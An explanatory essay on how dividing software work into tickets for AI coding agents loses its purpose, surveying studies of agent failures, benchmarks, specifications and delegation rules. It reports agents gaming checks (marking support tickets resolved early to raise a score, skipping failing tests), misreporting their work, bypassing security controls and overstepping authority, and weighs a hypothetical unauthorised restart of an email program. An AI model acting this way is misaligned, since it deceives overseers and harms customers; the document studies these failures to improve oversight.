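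In one programming case, the untrained model moved some helper functions that other parts of a program used. It checked that the functions were available in their new place but didn't search for code that still called them in the old one. The change would have looked complete to anyone who read only the changed lines, because the broken code was in files the model hadn't touched.

A single agent carried out each of these tasks from start to finish, so errors between levels can occur without several workers or tickets. After training, the model ran a formal test in 73.3% of programming runs, up from 37.5%, which is encouraging. But the study can't show how often agents lose a purpose in this way, because Ritchie and colleagues looked only at tasks where training had turned a failure into a success, picked their examples for clarity, and trained one model once.

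### What users notice and what they miss

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, and excluded complaints that an agent wasn't capable enough. Using a language model to classify the posts, they found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

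The last column of this table is an inference from the definitions of the groups and not a finding of the study.

| Group | Share of reported failures | What an overseer with only the ticket and the result could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping early | 29.0% | Unfinished work, but not the waste |
| Ignoring instructions or departing from the plan | 26.8% | Much of it, if the ticket contains the instruction |
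| Giving an inaccurate account of the work | 17.3% | Only what they check against the result |
| Overstepping or misjudging its authority | 15.7% | Extra changes to the code, but not actions elsewhere |
| Flattery, overconfidence and similar faults | 6.8% | Little, since these occur mainly in conversation |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Little, unless the result itself displays it |
| Passing the check and missing the point | 1.9% | Nothing, unless they know the point |

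The last group comes closest to lost intent. One user described an agent that the team measured on how quickly it resolved customer support tickets. The agent raised its score by marking tickets resolved before customers had confirmed their problems were fixed. Another user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped.

The 1.9% share includes only failures that people noticed and posted about, so agents may miss the point more often than it suggests. Mittal and colleagues also warn against reading the shares as frequencies. They showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users, and the ranking by how many had experienced each failure was almost unrelated to the ranking on Reddit. Of the 17 users asked about work that passes the check but misses the point, four said it had happened to them. These figures are rough too, because only 14 to 17 people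 rated each category.

The same users tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. The users rated bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done as relatively serious and hard to notice. However, they were judging short written scenarios, and may have rated some failures as serious because those failures sounded easy to miss.

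Reports of agents ignoring instructions or departing from plans fell from 31.4% to 20.7% of monthly failures over the 18 months. Agents have probably become better at doing what users tell them. If so, comparing a result with its instructions will catch a smaller share of the remaining failures.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Automated tests are the most limited form of review. To measure how much they miss, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 agent-written changes for SWE-bench Verified. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of those.

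METR used that 68% as its baseline, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem in the issue.

These results support ticket-by-ticket review as much as they count against tests. The maintainers reviewed changes one at a time and found faults that the tests had missed, because they knew what their projects were for and how the code fitted together. An overseer without that knowledge might have approved the same changes.

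The study can't reveal most hidden failures, though. Nobody checked whether two accepted changes worked together, or whether the people who had raised the issues got what they wanted. The changes were also small. The human versions averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study of 18 tasks. Agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review.

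*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, applies a similar standard to current models. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks for Cognition from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. The agent receives an informal request and must work out the constraints it implies, such as reusing existing code and following the project's conventions.

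For the first version of the benchmark, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes some grading criteria as blocking, meaning that failing one would make a maintainer refuse the change outright. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

The best score at launch in October was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%, according to Anthropic figures reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). A change can earn partial credit, so the score is not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge.

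Weaker models' scores fell much more than the leaders' when Cognition made the benchmark harder. Eight models Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. The new tasks involve larger changes and have 43% more blocking criteria, with more emphasis on thoroughness. An organization that uses a cheap model because it did nearly as well as the leaders on simpler tasks may therefore get considerably worse work when requests leave out more.

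Thoroughness covers what an agent should infer from the request and the existing code. For example, the request may describe a bug in one place when similar code has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the reported instance has done what it was asked, and an overseer who compares the change with the request will see a correct fix. Fixing the other instance is necessary work that nobody put in the ticket, so the benchmark measures one kind of hidden failure on a small scale.

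Building the benchmark also exposed faults in work that people had already accepted. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found subtle cases that the original changes handled wrongly. During one audit, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in a project's own version. Ordinary review of a single change evidently misses some faults in it, even when the reviewers know the project well.

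The FrontierCode benchmark still tests one request at a time. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes each task in the previous version as a repository paired with a single issue, and Cognition kept most of the method for 2.0. A model could get a perfect score but produce changes that conflict when a team merges 20 of them in a week.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models tasks from its own operations, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Because the judges were closer to the people who wanted the work, this is a better measure of intent than a set of tests, although work can fall short of an employer's standard for many reasons besides a misunderstood purpose.

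### Twice the pull requests and 30% more releases

Studies of working programmers can show what happens after a merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted (undid) did not rise.

The unchanged share of reverted pull requests is a point in favor of agents' work, because it should have risen if the extra changes had often been plainly wrong. But with twice as many pull requests, the same share means about twice as many reversals per developer, so people may have had more failures to deal with.

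People revert a change only when they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best response. The tracking page that no customer can find breaks nothing, so nobody would revert it. If the shop noticed that its page showed hour-old statuses, a developer would probably submit another change to fix it, which would count as one more pull request. The measure helps detect changes that do obvious damage, but it does little to identify changes that work but serve no purpose.

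MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages applied to the same programmers, there would now be about twice as much coding activity per release as before.

Loss of intent could produce this pattern, because a team can close many tickets without finishing anything worth releasing. But the pattern could have other causes. Testing and approval may take as long as before, so finished code waits in a queue. Teams may put more into each release. Developers may also use AI for experiments and internal tools they never meant to publish.

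Downloads are a better measure of whether anyone wanted the result, but they also depend on publicity and competition, and an improvement to a program people already have may bring no new downloads. The two studies are consistent, since a change can remain in the code without ever reaching a user. Reverts and releases don't measure how often the purpose of the work was lost. To find that out, researchers would have to record what each piece of work was supposed to achieve and later check whether it did.

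### What reviewing small changes makes visible

Splitting work into tickets also makes some failures easier to see. An overseer can read 17 changed lines carefully but will probably skim 3,000. If the address appears on the neighbor's tracking link, the overseer will spot it more easily in a small change to that link than in a complete rebuild of the site. The overseer can also see from the ticket why each change exists, so unrelated edits stand out. If something goes wrong, the team can undo one change and keep the others.

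Reviewing the whole project as a single submission would not necessarily be better. The reviewer could compare it with the whole goal but might be unable to find the flaw in it, as with obfuscated arguments. A small piece that a person can judge may be more useful than a complete view that nobody can understand.

Integration tests, which run several parts of a system together, can catch some of what ticket review misses. Such a test could have caught the shop's outdated statuses by comparing the page with the courier's latest record after 20 minutes. A test that used a made-up courier status would have passed, because the status would never have changed. Someone has to suspect that two parts might conflict before they can write a test for it, so integration tests work best for conflicts that a team has met before.

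Users notice many failures that tests don't cover. The shop's customers will phone if they can't find the tracking page, and their calls would eventually lead somebody to the missing link. But users report a failure only after it has done harm, and only if they know something is wrong and bother to mention it. A firm whose subscription lapsed because of an unread email might switch to a competitor instead. People who see a stranger's address may not realize the shop has a rule against showing it. Customers wouldn't complain about a one-click cancel button, because it serves their interests at the shop's expense.

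Experience also makes overseers better at noticing failures. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to spot than did people who only thought it plausible. After an agent changed more than it should have, one participant discarded its work, redid the fix by hand, and began routinely reading the changed lines instead of trusting the agent's summary. That habit would help an overseer catch extra or missing changes in one pull request, but not notice that a needed ticket was never written.

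### Causing a failure and hiding it

Splitting the work causes some of these failures and only makes others, which would have happened anyway, harder to see. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a single capable worker doing the whole project with all the information the organization had written down. If that worker would have avoided the mistake, the splitting caused it.

| Failure | Splitting caused it if | Splitting only hid it if |
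|---|---|---|
| Missing work | One worker would have done the missing part as a matter of course | Nobody would have thought of it |
| Conflict between tickets | Two workers made reasonable choices without knowing about each other's | The managers had asked for incompatible things |
| Composition failure | The records showed that an assumption was false, but no ticket mentioned it | Everyone believed the assumption |
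| Breach of a constraint | The epic contained the rule and the ticket left it out | Nobody had written the rule down |
| Changed goal | The managers updated the epic and the old tickets stayed the same | The managers changed their minds and updated nothing |

When Kimi Code's planner split up a project, it left the core module unassigned. Splitting caused this gap, since an agent working alone would probably have noticed that there was no program before it finished the examples and documentation. The scheduling and library errors in Ritchie and colleagues' study had other causes, because one agent made them with the entire task in front of it. Dividing those tasks into tickets would have left the same errors and given the organization fewer chances to notice them.

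Many real cases fall between the two columns, because doing the whole job gives a worker chances to learn things that nobody had written down. If one agent had done all three of the card company's tasks, bounced test emails might have led it to reconsider before writing the code that suspends unpaid accounts. Because the work was split, the agent that saw the bounces did not work on suspensions.

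## Ways of keeping the purpose attached to the work

The simplest remedy for a failure like the card company's is to split the work less. An organization can also split the work as before and either state the purpose in each ticket or check afterwards whether the finished tickets achieved it.

### The dispute over ticket size

A planner can write one large ticket for a whole outcome, such as "a customer whose card fails finds out in time to fix it", and leave the steps to the agent. This mainly prevents missing work and conflicts between tickets, because a single agent sees all the parts. Going from twenty tickets to five reduces the number of pairs that could conflict from 190 to ten. OpenAI's Symphony team moved in this direction when it began giving agents objectives instead of fixed steps.

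Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI open-sources Symphony, a spec for orchestrating Codex agents*, quotes one of the team, Zach Brock, who wants agents to have the goal to "convince a human to merge this code". That goal is much broader than a narrow instruction, but it isn't the purpose of the work, because an agent could convince an overseer to merge a tracking page that no customer will find.

Atlassian argues for small tickets by describing how about five of its engineers built an application for planning employees' pay. They wrote about 180 tickets each, compared with 43 each for a similar product that another team had built in the traditional way. The tight scope reportedly stopped agents from inventing requirements and kept engineers running agents in parallel from interfering with one another's work.

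A language model then scored 150 tickets from each product without knowing which product they came from. It rated 83% of the new team's tickets "agent-ready", against 6% of the traditional ones. These are a vendor's figures, and they measure how the tickets were written, not whether the application did what its users needed. Output per engineer was about five times higher, but Atlassian measured it by lines of code, complexity, database size and connections to other systems, all of which can grow without making a product more useful.

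The small tickets also came after a long discussion. The engineers walked through a prototype together, wrote down unusual cases and agreed on a design. They gave a planning agent the requirements, the design, the code and a transcript of the meeting. A team that copied only the small tickets would miss the work of deciding what they wanted.

Raykar, in *The quality of AI-assisted software depends on unit of work management*, takes a position between the two. If an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake on each turn and nobody corrects its mistakes, a job of ten turns succeeds 60% of the time and a job of fifty turns 8% of the time. Raykar therefore wants small units with a checkpoint after each, but every unit should deliver something of value to the business, as a user story does. At the shop, "a customer can find out where a parcel is" would qualify, but "store the courier's status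 code" would not, because nobody outside the development team could tell whether it had helped.

Agents correct many of their own mistakes, and they can now work for much longer. Raykar was writing about GPT-5, which managed tasks of about two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The argument from reliability is therefore weaker, but people still need results that they can judge.

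Karri Saarinen, Linear's chief executive, thinks agents should start from customer feedback, discussions, decisions, plans and code rather than from tickets. Sawers explains that the agents would create or update tickets from this material when they needed them. An agent that read the shop's call notes might notice that customers didn't know about the tracking page, a problem nobody had put in a ticket.

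Linear sells a system for holding this context. Its main new figure measures the volume of work that agents completed, which rose fivefold in three months. Without a ticket, an overseer has no agreed statement to compare the result with. If the agent writes the ticket itself and misreads the purpose, the ticket and the result can match each other and both be wrong.

### A statement of purpose in every ticket

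Armies face a more severe version of this problem, because a plan may stop making sense once the fighting starts and the commander may be out of reach. US Army orders include the commander's intent, a short statement of what the operation is for, so that subordinates can pursue that aim even when their assigned task has become impossible or pointless.

A planner could do the same in a few sentences. Every ticket under the shop's epic might include this:

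> Purpose: fewer customers should need to phone about parcels in December. Long waits are making callers cancel, so don't make it harder to phone or easier to cancel. Never show an address to someone who has only an order number.

With this statement in the ticket, an agent has a reason to translate "EXC-04" and to leave out the one-click cancel button. The statement gives the agent goals, constraints and reasons that would otherwise stay in the epic or in people's heads, but it doesn't help when the planner has the facts wrong.

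In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck, then a US Army lieutenant colonel, tested whether officers who had both orders and a statement of intent would act as their commander wanted. The commanders of four battalions each received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back.

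Each company commander then faced two unexpected situations. In one, something prevented the company from doing its task, but the company could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders had already described the responses they expected, and they judged the company commanders' answers against those descriptions.

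The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 answers, or 53%. Three of those matched only by coincidence, because the officer had misread the situation. Another three differed substantially from what the commander had described, but the commander accepted them because the officer was thinking along the right lines. Without these six, the match rate was 11 of 32, or 34%. Officers who had served under their commander for longer, up to 21 months, did not clearly do better.

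The experiment had no group that worked from orders alone, so it does not measure how much the statements of intent helped. The 32 answers also came from only 16 officers. Still, trained officers who had studied the order for a week did what their commander wanted only about a third of the time, by the strict count. A sentence stating the purpose of a ticket is also unlikely to settle every case.

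The officers whose answers matched had referred to the statement of intent, and the others generally had not. A harness can remove that difference by putting the statement in every prompt, but other causes of mismatch would remain. Some officers kept to their assigned task when events nearby threatened the larger aim, and some disagreed with their commander about what a term such as "delay" meant, much as the shop's staff might disagree about "delivered".

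Planners could also use Shattuck's method to test tickets with little effort. Before work starts, a planner could describe a surprise to the agent, such as the courier's system going down for a day, ask what it would do, and compare the answer with their own. A statement of purpose takes a few minutes to write. Updating it takes more work, because when the goal changes, somebody has to correct every ticket that contains the old one. Storing the statement in one place and having the harness copy it into each prompt would avoid that.

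### Specifications, decision records and links

In spec-driven development, people and agents write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before an agent writes any code. The files stay with the code, so later agents can read decisions that would otherwise disappear when a chat session ends. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes the specification as the one artifact that developers can review before code exists, which lets them catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix.

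For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, analyzed Reddit discussions and examined 266 active public repositories. Most participants said agents worked more reliably from specifications, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. Some said drafting the specification had made them clearer about what they wanted, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this clarity may account for much of the benefit.

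A specification may help less if an agent writes it alone. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts in which students asked an agent to write the specification. Half of these prompts were 120 words or fewer, and in the shortest, the student only told the agent that it could write the spec.

One team in the Reddit discussions reported that the method used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long, and that they couldn't prove it had improved the code. Specifications also go out of date. If a specification says that a login expires after 30 minutes and the code allows 60, a check can find the disagreement, but a person has to decide which is right. Agarwal and colleagues also found that most archived records describe what changed but not why.

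A decision record is a short file that states a decision, its context and its consequences, and is meant to preserve the reasons behind it. Storey recommends these records as a remedy for intent debt. The shop could use one to record its address rule and the complaint that led to it. Architects quoted in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) let AI draft such records but insisted on human judgment for the reasons. That seems wise, because an agent that wasn't told the reason can only make a plausible guess.

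Few teams write many of these records. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) notes that about half of the repositories in earlier research held only one to five. *Lore* (2026) says that separate files routinely go stale, and proposes putting the reasons in commit messages, the notes that developers attach to each change. The reason then stays with the change it explains, and developers can record decisions too small for a separate document. But developers seldom read old commit messages, and a team can lose some of the messages when it merges several commits into one.

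Requirements engineers use the word "traceability" for links from a goal through its requirements to the code. A reviewer can follow them upward to see what a change is for, or downward to find a goal that no change serves. In the student projects, only 39% of added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. The share was above 90% in four projects, 2% in one and zero in another. A link shows only that somebody named a specification, so a reviewer still has to check that the code meets it.

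Some teams use the plan to limit the agent as well as inform it. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied a procedure in which an agent may change only the files listed in its task. The agent left one undeclared change in the folder of finished work, and an automatic check caught it. Only 288 of the 581 planned tasks were finished. An agent that keeps to its list is easier to supervise, but if the planner leaves off a necessary file, the agent will not change it.

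### Do such files improve the results?

Many teams give agents a context file, such as AGENTS.md, that describes the project and its rules. The harness loads it at the start of every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from less familiar ones. Model-written files slightly lowered the success rate, while developer-written files raised it by an average of 2.4%. Neither effect was statistically significant, and costs rose by more than 20%.

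Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable benefit, in 288 runs on 17 tasks:

| How the agent received the context | Claude Code passed | Codex passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in every prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages to look up when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had lacked skill more than information. One task required the program to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent made the program retry after the failure instead. The study was small, however, and Khatri calculated that a test of this size would miss even a 30-point improvement more than 40% of the time.

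Both studies counted a task as solved if the code passed tests, so they measured programming success more than whether the work served its purpose. A page that reveals a customer's address can pass every test. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the 138 newer requests as detailed, standardized descriptions, which left fewer gaps for a context file to fill. However, they found that agents followed the instructions in the files, which matters more than the average success rate when an agent couldn't otherwise know a rule, like those withheld in AM-Bench.

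A context file helps only if it is accurate. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 of these files with the code they described. Only about 2% of the statements about where things were located were real errors. But of 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, the code already broke 33 (18%) when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. The rules often described the design a team wanted rather than the existing one.

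The shop would create the same confusion if it wrote in the file that no page may show a delivery address while three old pages still did. An agent would see a rule in the file that the code breaks. If the file also included the reason for the rule, the agent could work out whether the old pages were exceptions or mistakes. In an earlier census that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of the instructions that projects gave their agents included no reason.

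### Checking the goal itself

A team can write an acceptance test for the parent goal before it writes any tickets. For the card company, the test could create a customer whose account mailbox nobody reads, decline the card, and check whether anyone able to fix the problem learns of it within seven days. The company's three finished tickets would fail this test. Somebody would have to think of the unread mailbox, but only once rather than separately for each ticket.

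People with limited time may get more from working on these tests than from reading code. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, most practitioners who set or checked acceptance criteria themselves, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not mention verification as a problem, though this is only an association. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can spread to all three.

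*CodeSpec* (2026) tests a system that gives agents executable specifications for whole features. On 200 tasks, its pass rate was 49.9%, against 37.1% to 46.1% for four other systems that used the same model. It cost 16 cents per task, and the others cost 9 to 15 cents. The gain was mostly partial progress, since CodeSpec completed 28 features and the next best system completed 26. On a set of 100 tasks, CodeSpec completed 17 and a simpler system completed 24.

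A reviewer who sees all the tickets together can look for missing work and conflicts, first in the planner's list and later in the merged changes. The best evidence for this is indirect and comes from Naur's compiler case, where the original team saw at once that several proposed extensions would ruin the design. This review takes attention, which is already scarce. Atlassian's team found that people alone could barely keep up with reviewing single changes.

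Only measurement after release can test assumptions about how customers behave. Suppose the shop shows the tracking page to half its customers in November. For every 1,000 orders, customers with the page make 45 calls about parcels and the others make 60. The page has cut calls by a quarter, but the goal was to halve them, so the epic should stay open even though every ticket is closed. The shop should also count canceled orders, or the one-click cancel button would look like a success.

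These figures arrive late, and a small shop may need months to collect enough orders. But they don't depend on anyone having predicted what would go wrong.

### Rules for delegating

Teams can't run every check on every ticket. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose matching oversight to the task. Their criteria include how easily someone can verify the result, whether anyone can undo it, how much harm a mistake would do and how subjective success is. An agent could translate courier codes with little supervision, because a person can check the list in a minute and correct it later. Canceling a customer's account would need closer control.

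They also propose "contract-first decomposition", in which a planner delegates a task only if someone can verify its result precisely. If a result is too subjective or expensive to verify, the planner keeps splitting the task until every piece can be checked with the methods available. This makes each piece safer to delegate, but it can lose the purpose. For example, "Customers understand the status" is hard to verify, so a planner might split it into "appears within two seconds" and "fits on a phone screen". A status that reads "EXC-04" passes both checks, though customers may not understand it. The proposal reserves a role for people in highly subjective tasks, which would help here if the planner recognized this task as highly subjective.

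The paper also describes the risk of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a worker carries out without thinking about them. When one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain because no step looks forbidden. The paper recommends that agents stop and challenge ambiguous requests, but only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, since people who receive too many approval requests start to approve them by habit. It proposes a design and reports no experiments.

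For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft and interviewed 15 of them. When deciding what to delegate, the managers considered whether the task was central to their professional identity, who would answer for the result, and how they and their colleagues would feel about it. They readily delegated meeting summaries and formatting, but hesitated over work such as specifications. One who had delegated a newsletter to AI said that mistakes in it would still reflect badly on the person whose name was on it.

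If product managers keep writing the specification, at least someone who knows the purpose will have written it down. The survey dates from spring 2025 and covered one division of a company that sells AI and urges its staff to use it. Only 17% of those invited replied. In Agarwal and colleagues' more recent interviews, agents drafted most specifications, while people supplied the intent and reviewed the drafts. A workable rule would let an agent draft tickets, provided that the person responsible for the goal approves the statement of purpose and the test of whether the goal has been met. This rule would be a change for VX Company, where product owners entered almost none of the tasks.

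### The price of more context

The main objection to these methods is that added context costs money, though reading it accounts for less of the cost than one might expect. The extra 20% cost in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests arose because agents followed the instructions and so explored, tested and reasoned more. Even a three-sentence statement of purpose could be expensive if it leads an agent to investigate every ticket as if it were a whole project.

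Too much context can also distract an agent. Raykar warns that a model's work gets worse when its prompt contains too much, and an agent that searches years of old specifications may follow a purpose the organization has abandoned. People have the same difficulty. Most of the tool users Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read only parts of specifications or had other agents review them.

Including the reason for a rule in a ticket can also compromise privacy. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks that need more context expose more private information. The shop's address rule, for example, might exist because a customer was hiding from an abusive former partner. Copying that reason into every ticket would spread the customer's history to every agent, log and outside service that handled the work, even though the rule is meant to protect customers' privacy. The shop could instead write that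 the rule protects people's safety and name an employee who knows the details.

Finally, an agent that knows the purpose has a reason to go beyond its instructions, which agents that know only their ticket rarely have. But the agent may have misunderstood the purpose.

### When the purpose and the agent's authority conflict

Suppose the shop automatically emails customers when a parcel is late. On a Friday evening in December, an agent working on a ticket to correct a spelling mistake in that email finds that the program that sends it has been off since Tuesday. 600 customers with late parcels have heard nothing. The agent has the password to restart the program, and restarting it would send all 600 emails at once. The shop allows only support staff to send messages to customers.

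Restarting the program seems to serve the purpose, which is to reduce phone calls. But the agent can't tell from what it sees whether the program crashed or someone switched it off. If it crashed, every hour of delay brings more calls. But the support manager may have switched it off because the courier was wrongly listing delivered parcels as late, and then sending 600 false warnings would bring far more calls than sending none.

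| Remedy | How it handles the case |
|---|---|
| Small ticket | The agent corrects the spelling and stays within its authority, but may not report the problem |
| Large ticket stated as an outcome | Restarting the program looks like part of the job, so the risk of overstepping is greatest |
| Statement of purpose | The agent has a reason to care about the 600 customers, and may restart the program unless the statement includes the limit |
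| Specification or decision record | It settles the matter if someone recorded why the program is off; an old specification may say that it should always run |
| Check on the goal | A daily count of late parcels without an email would have raised the alarm on Wednesday, but wouldn't tell the agent what to do |
| Delegation rules | The agent stops and asks someone with the authority to decide |

Atlassian's team ran into a flaw in small tickets. Its agents often noticed real problems while working on something else, but they had no easy way to record them, so the findings were lost when the session ended.

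Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible. Before an irreversible action, they want an agent either to take full responsibility for the consequences or to halt and request new authority. An AI agent can't take responsibility for an email that annoys 600 customers, so it should halt. They would also give an agent only the permissions its task requires, so one that corrects spelling wouldn't have the email account's password.

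An agent that halts can still finish its ticket, prepare the 600 emails as drafts, and tell the support manager what it found and what it doesn't know. The manager can then release or delete the drafts in a minute. But if the program had simply crashed and the manager doesn't see the message until Monday, the shop will spend the weekend answering calls that the emails would have prevented. The shop can shorten such delays by naming somebody to answer agents' urgent questions outside office hours, or by deciding in advance that an agent may send up to 20 emails with approved wording when nobody replies within an hour.
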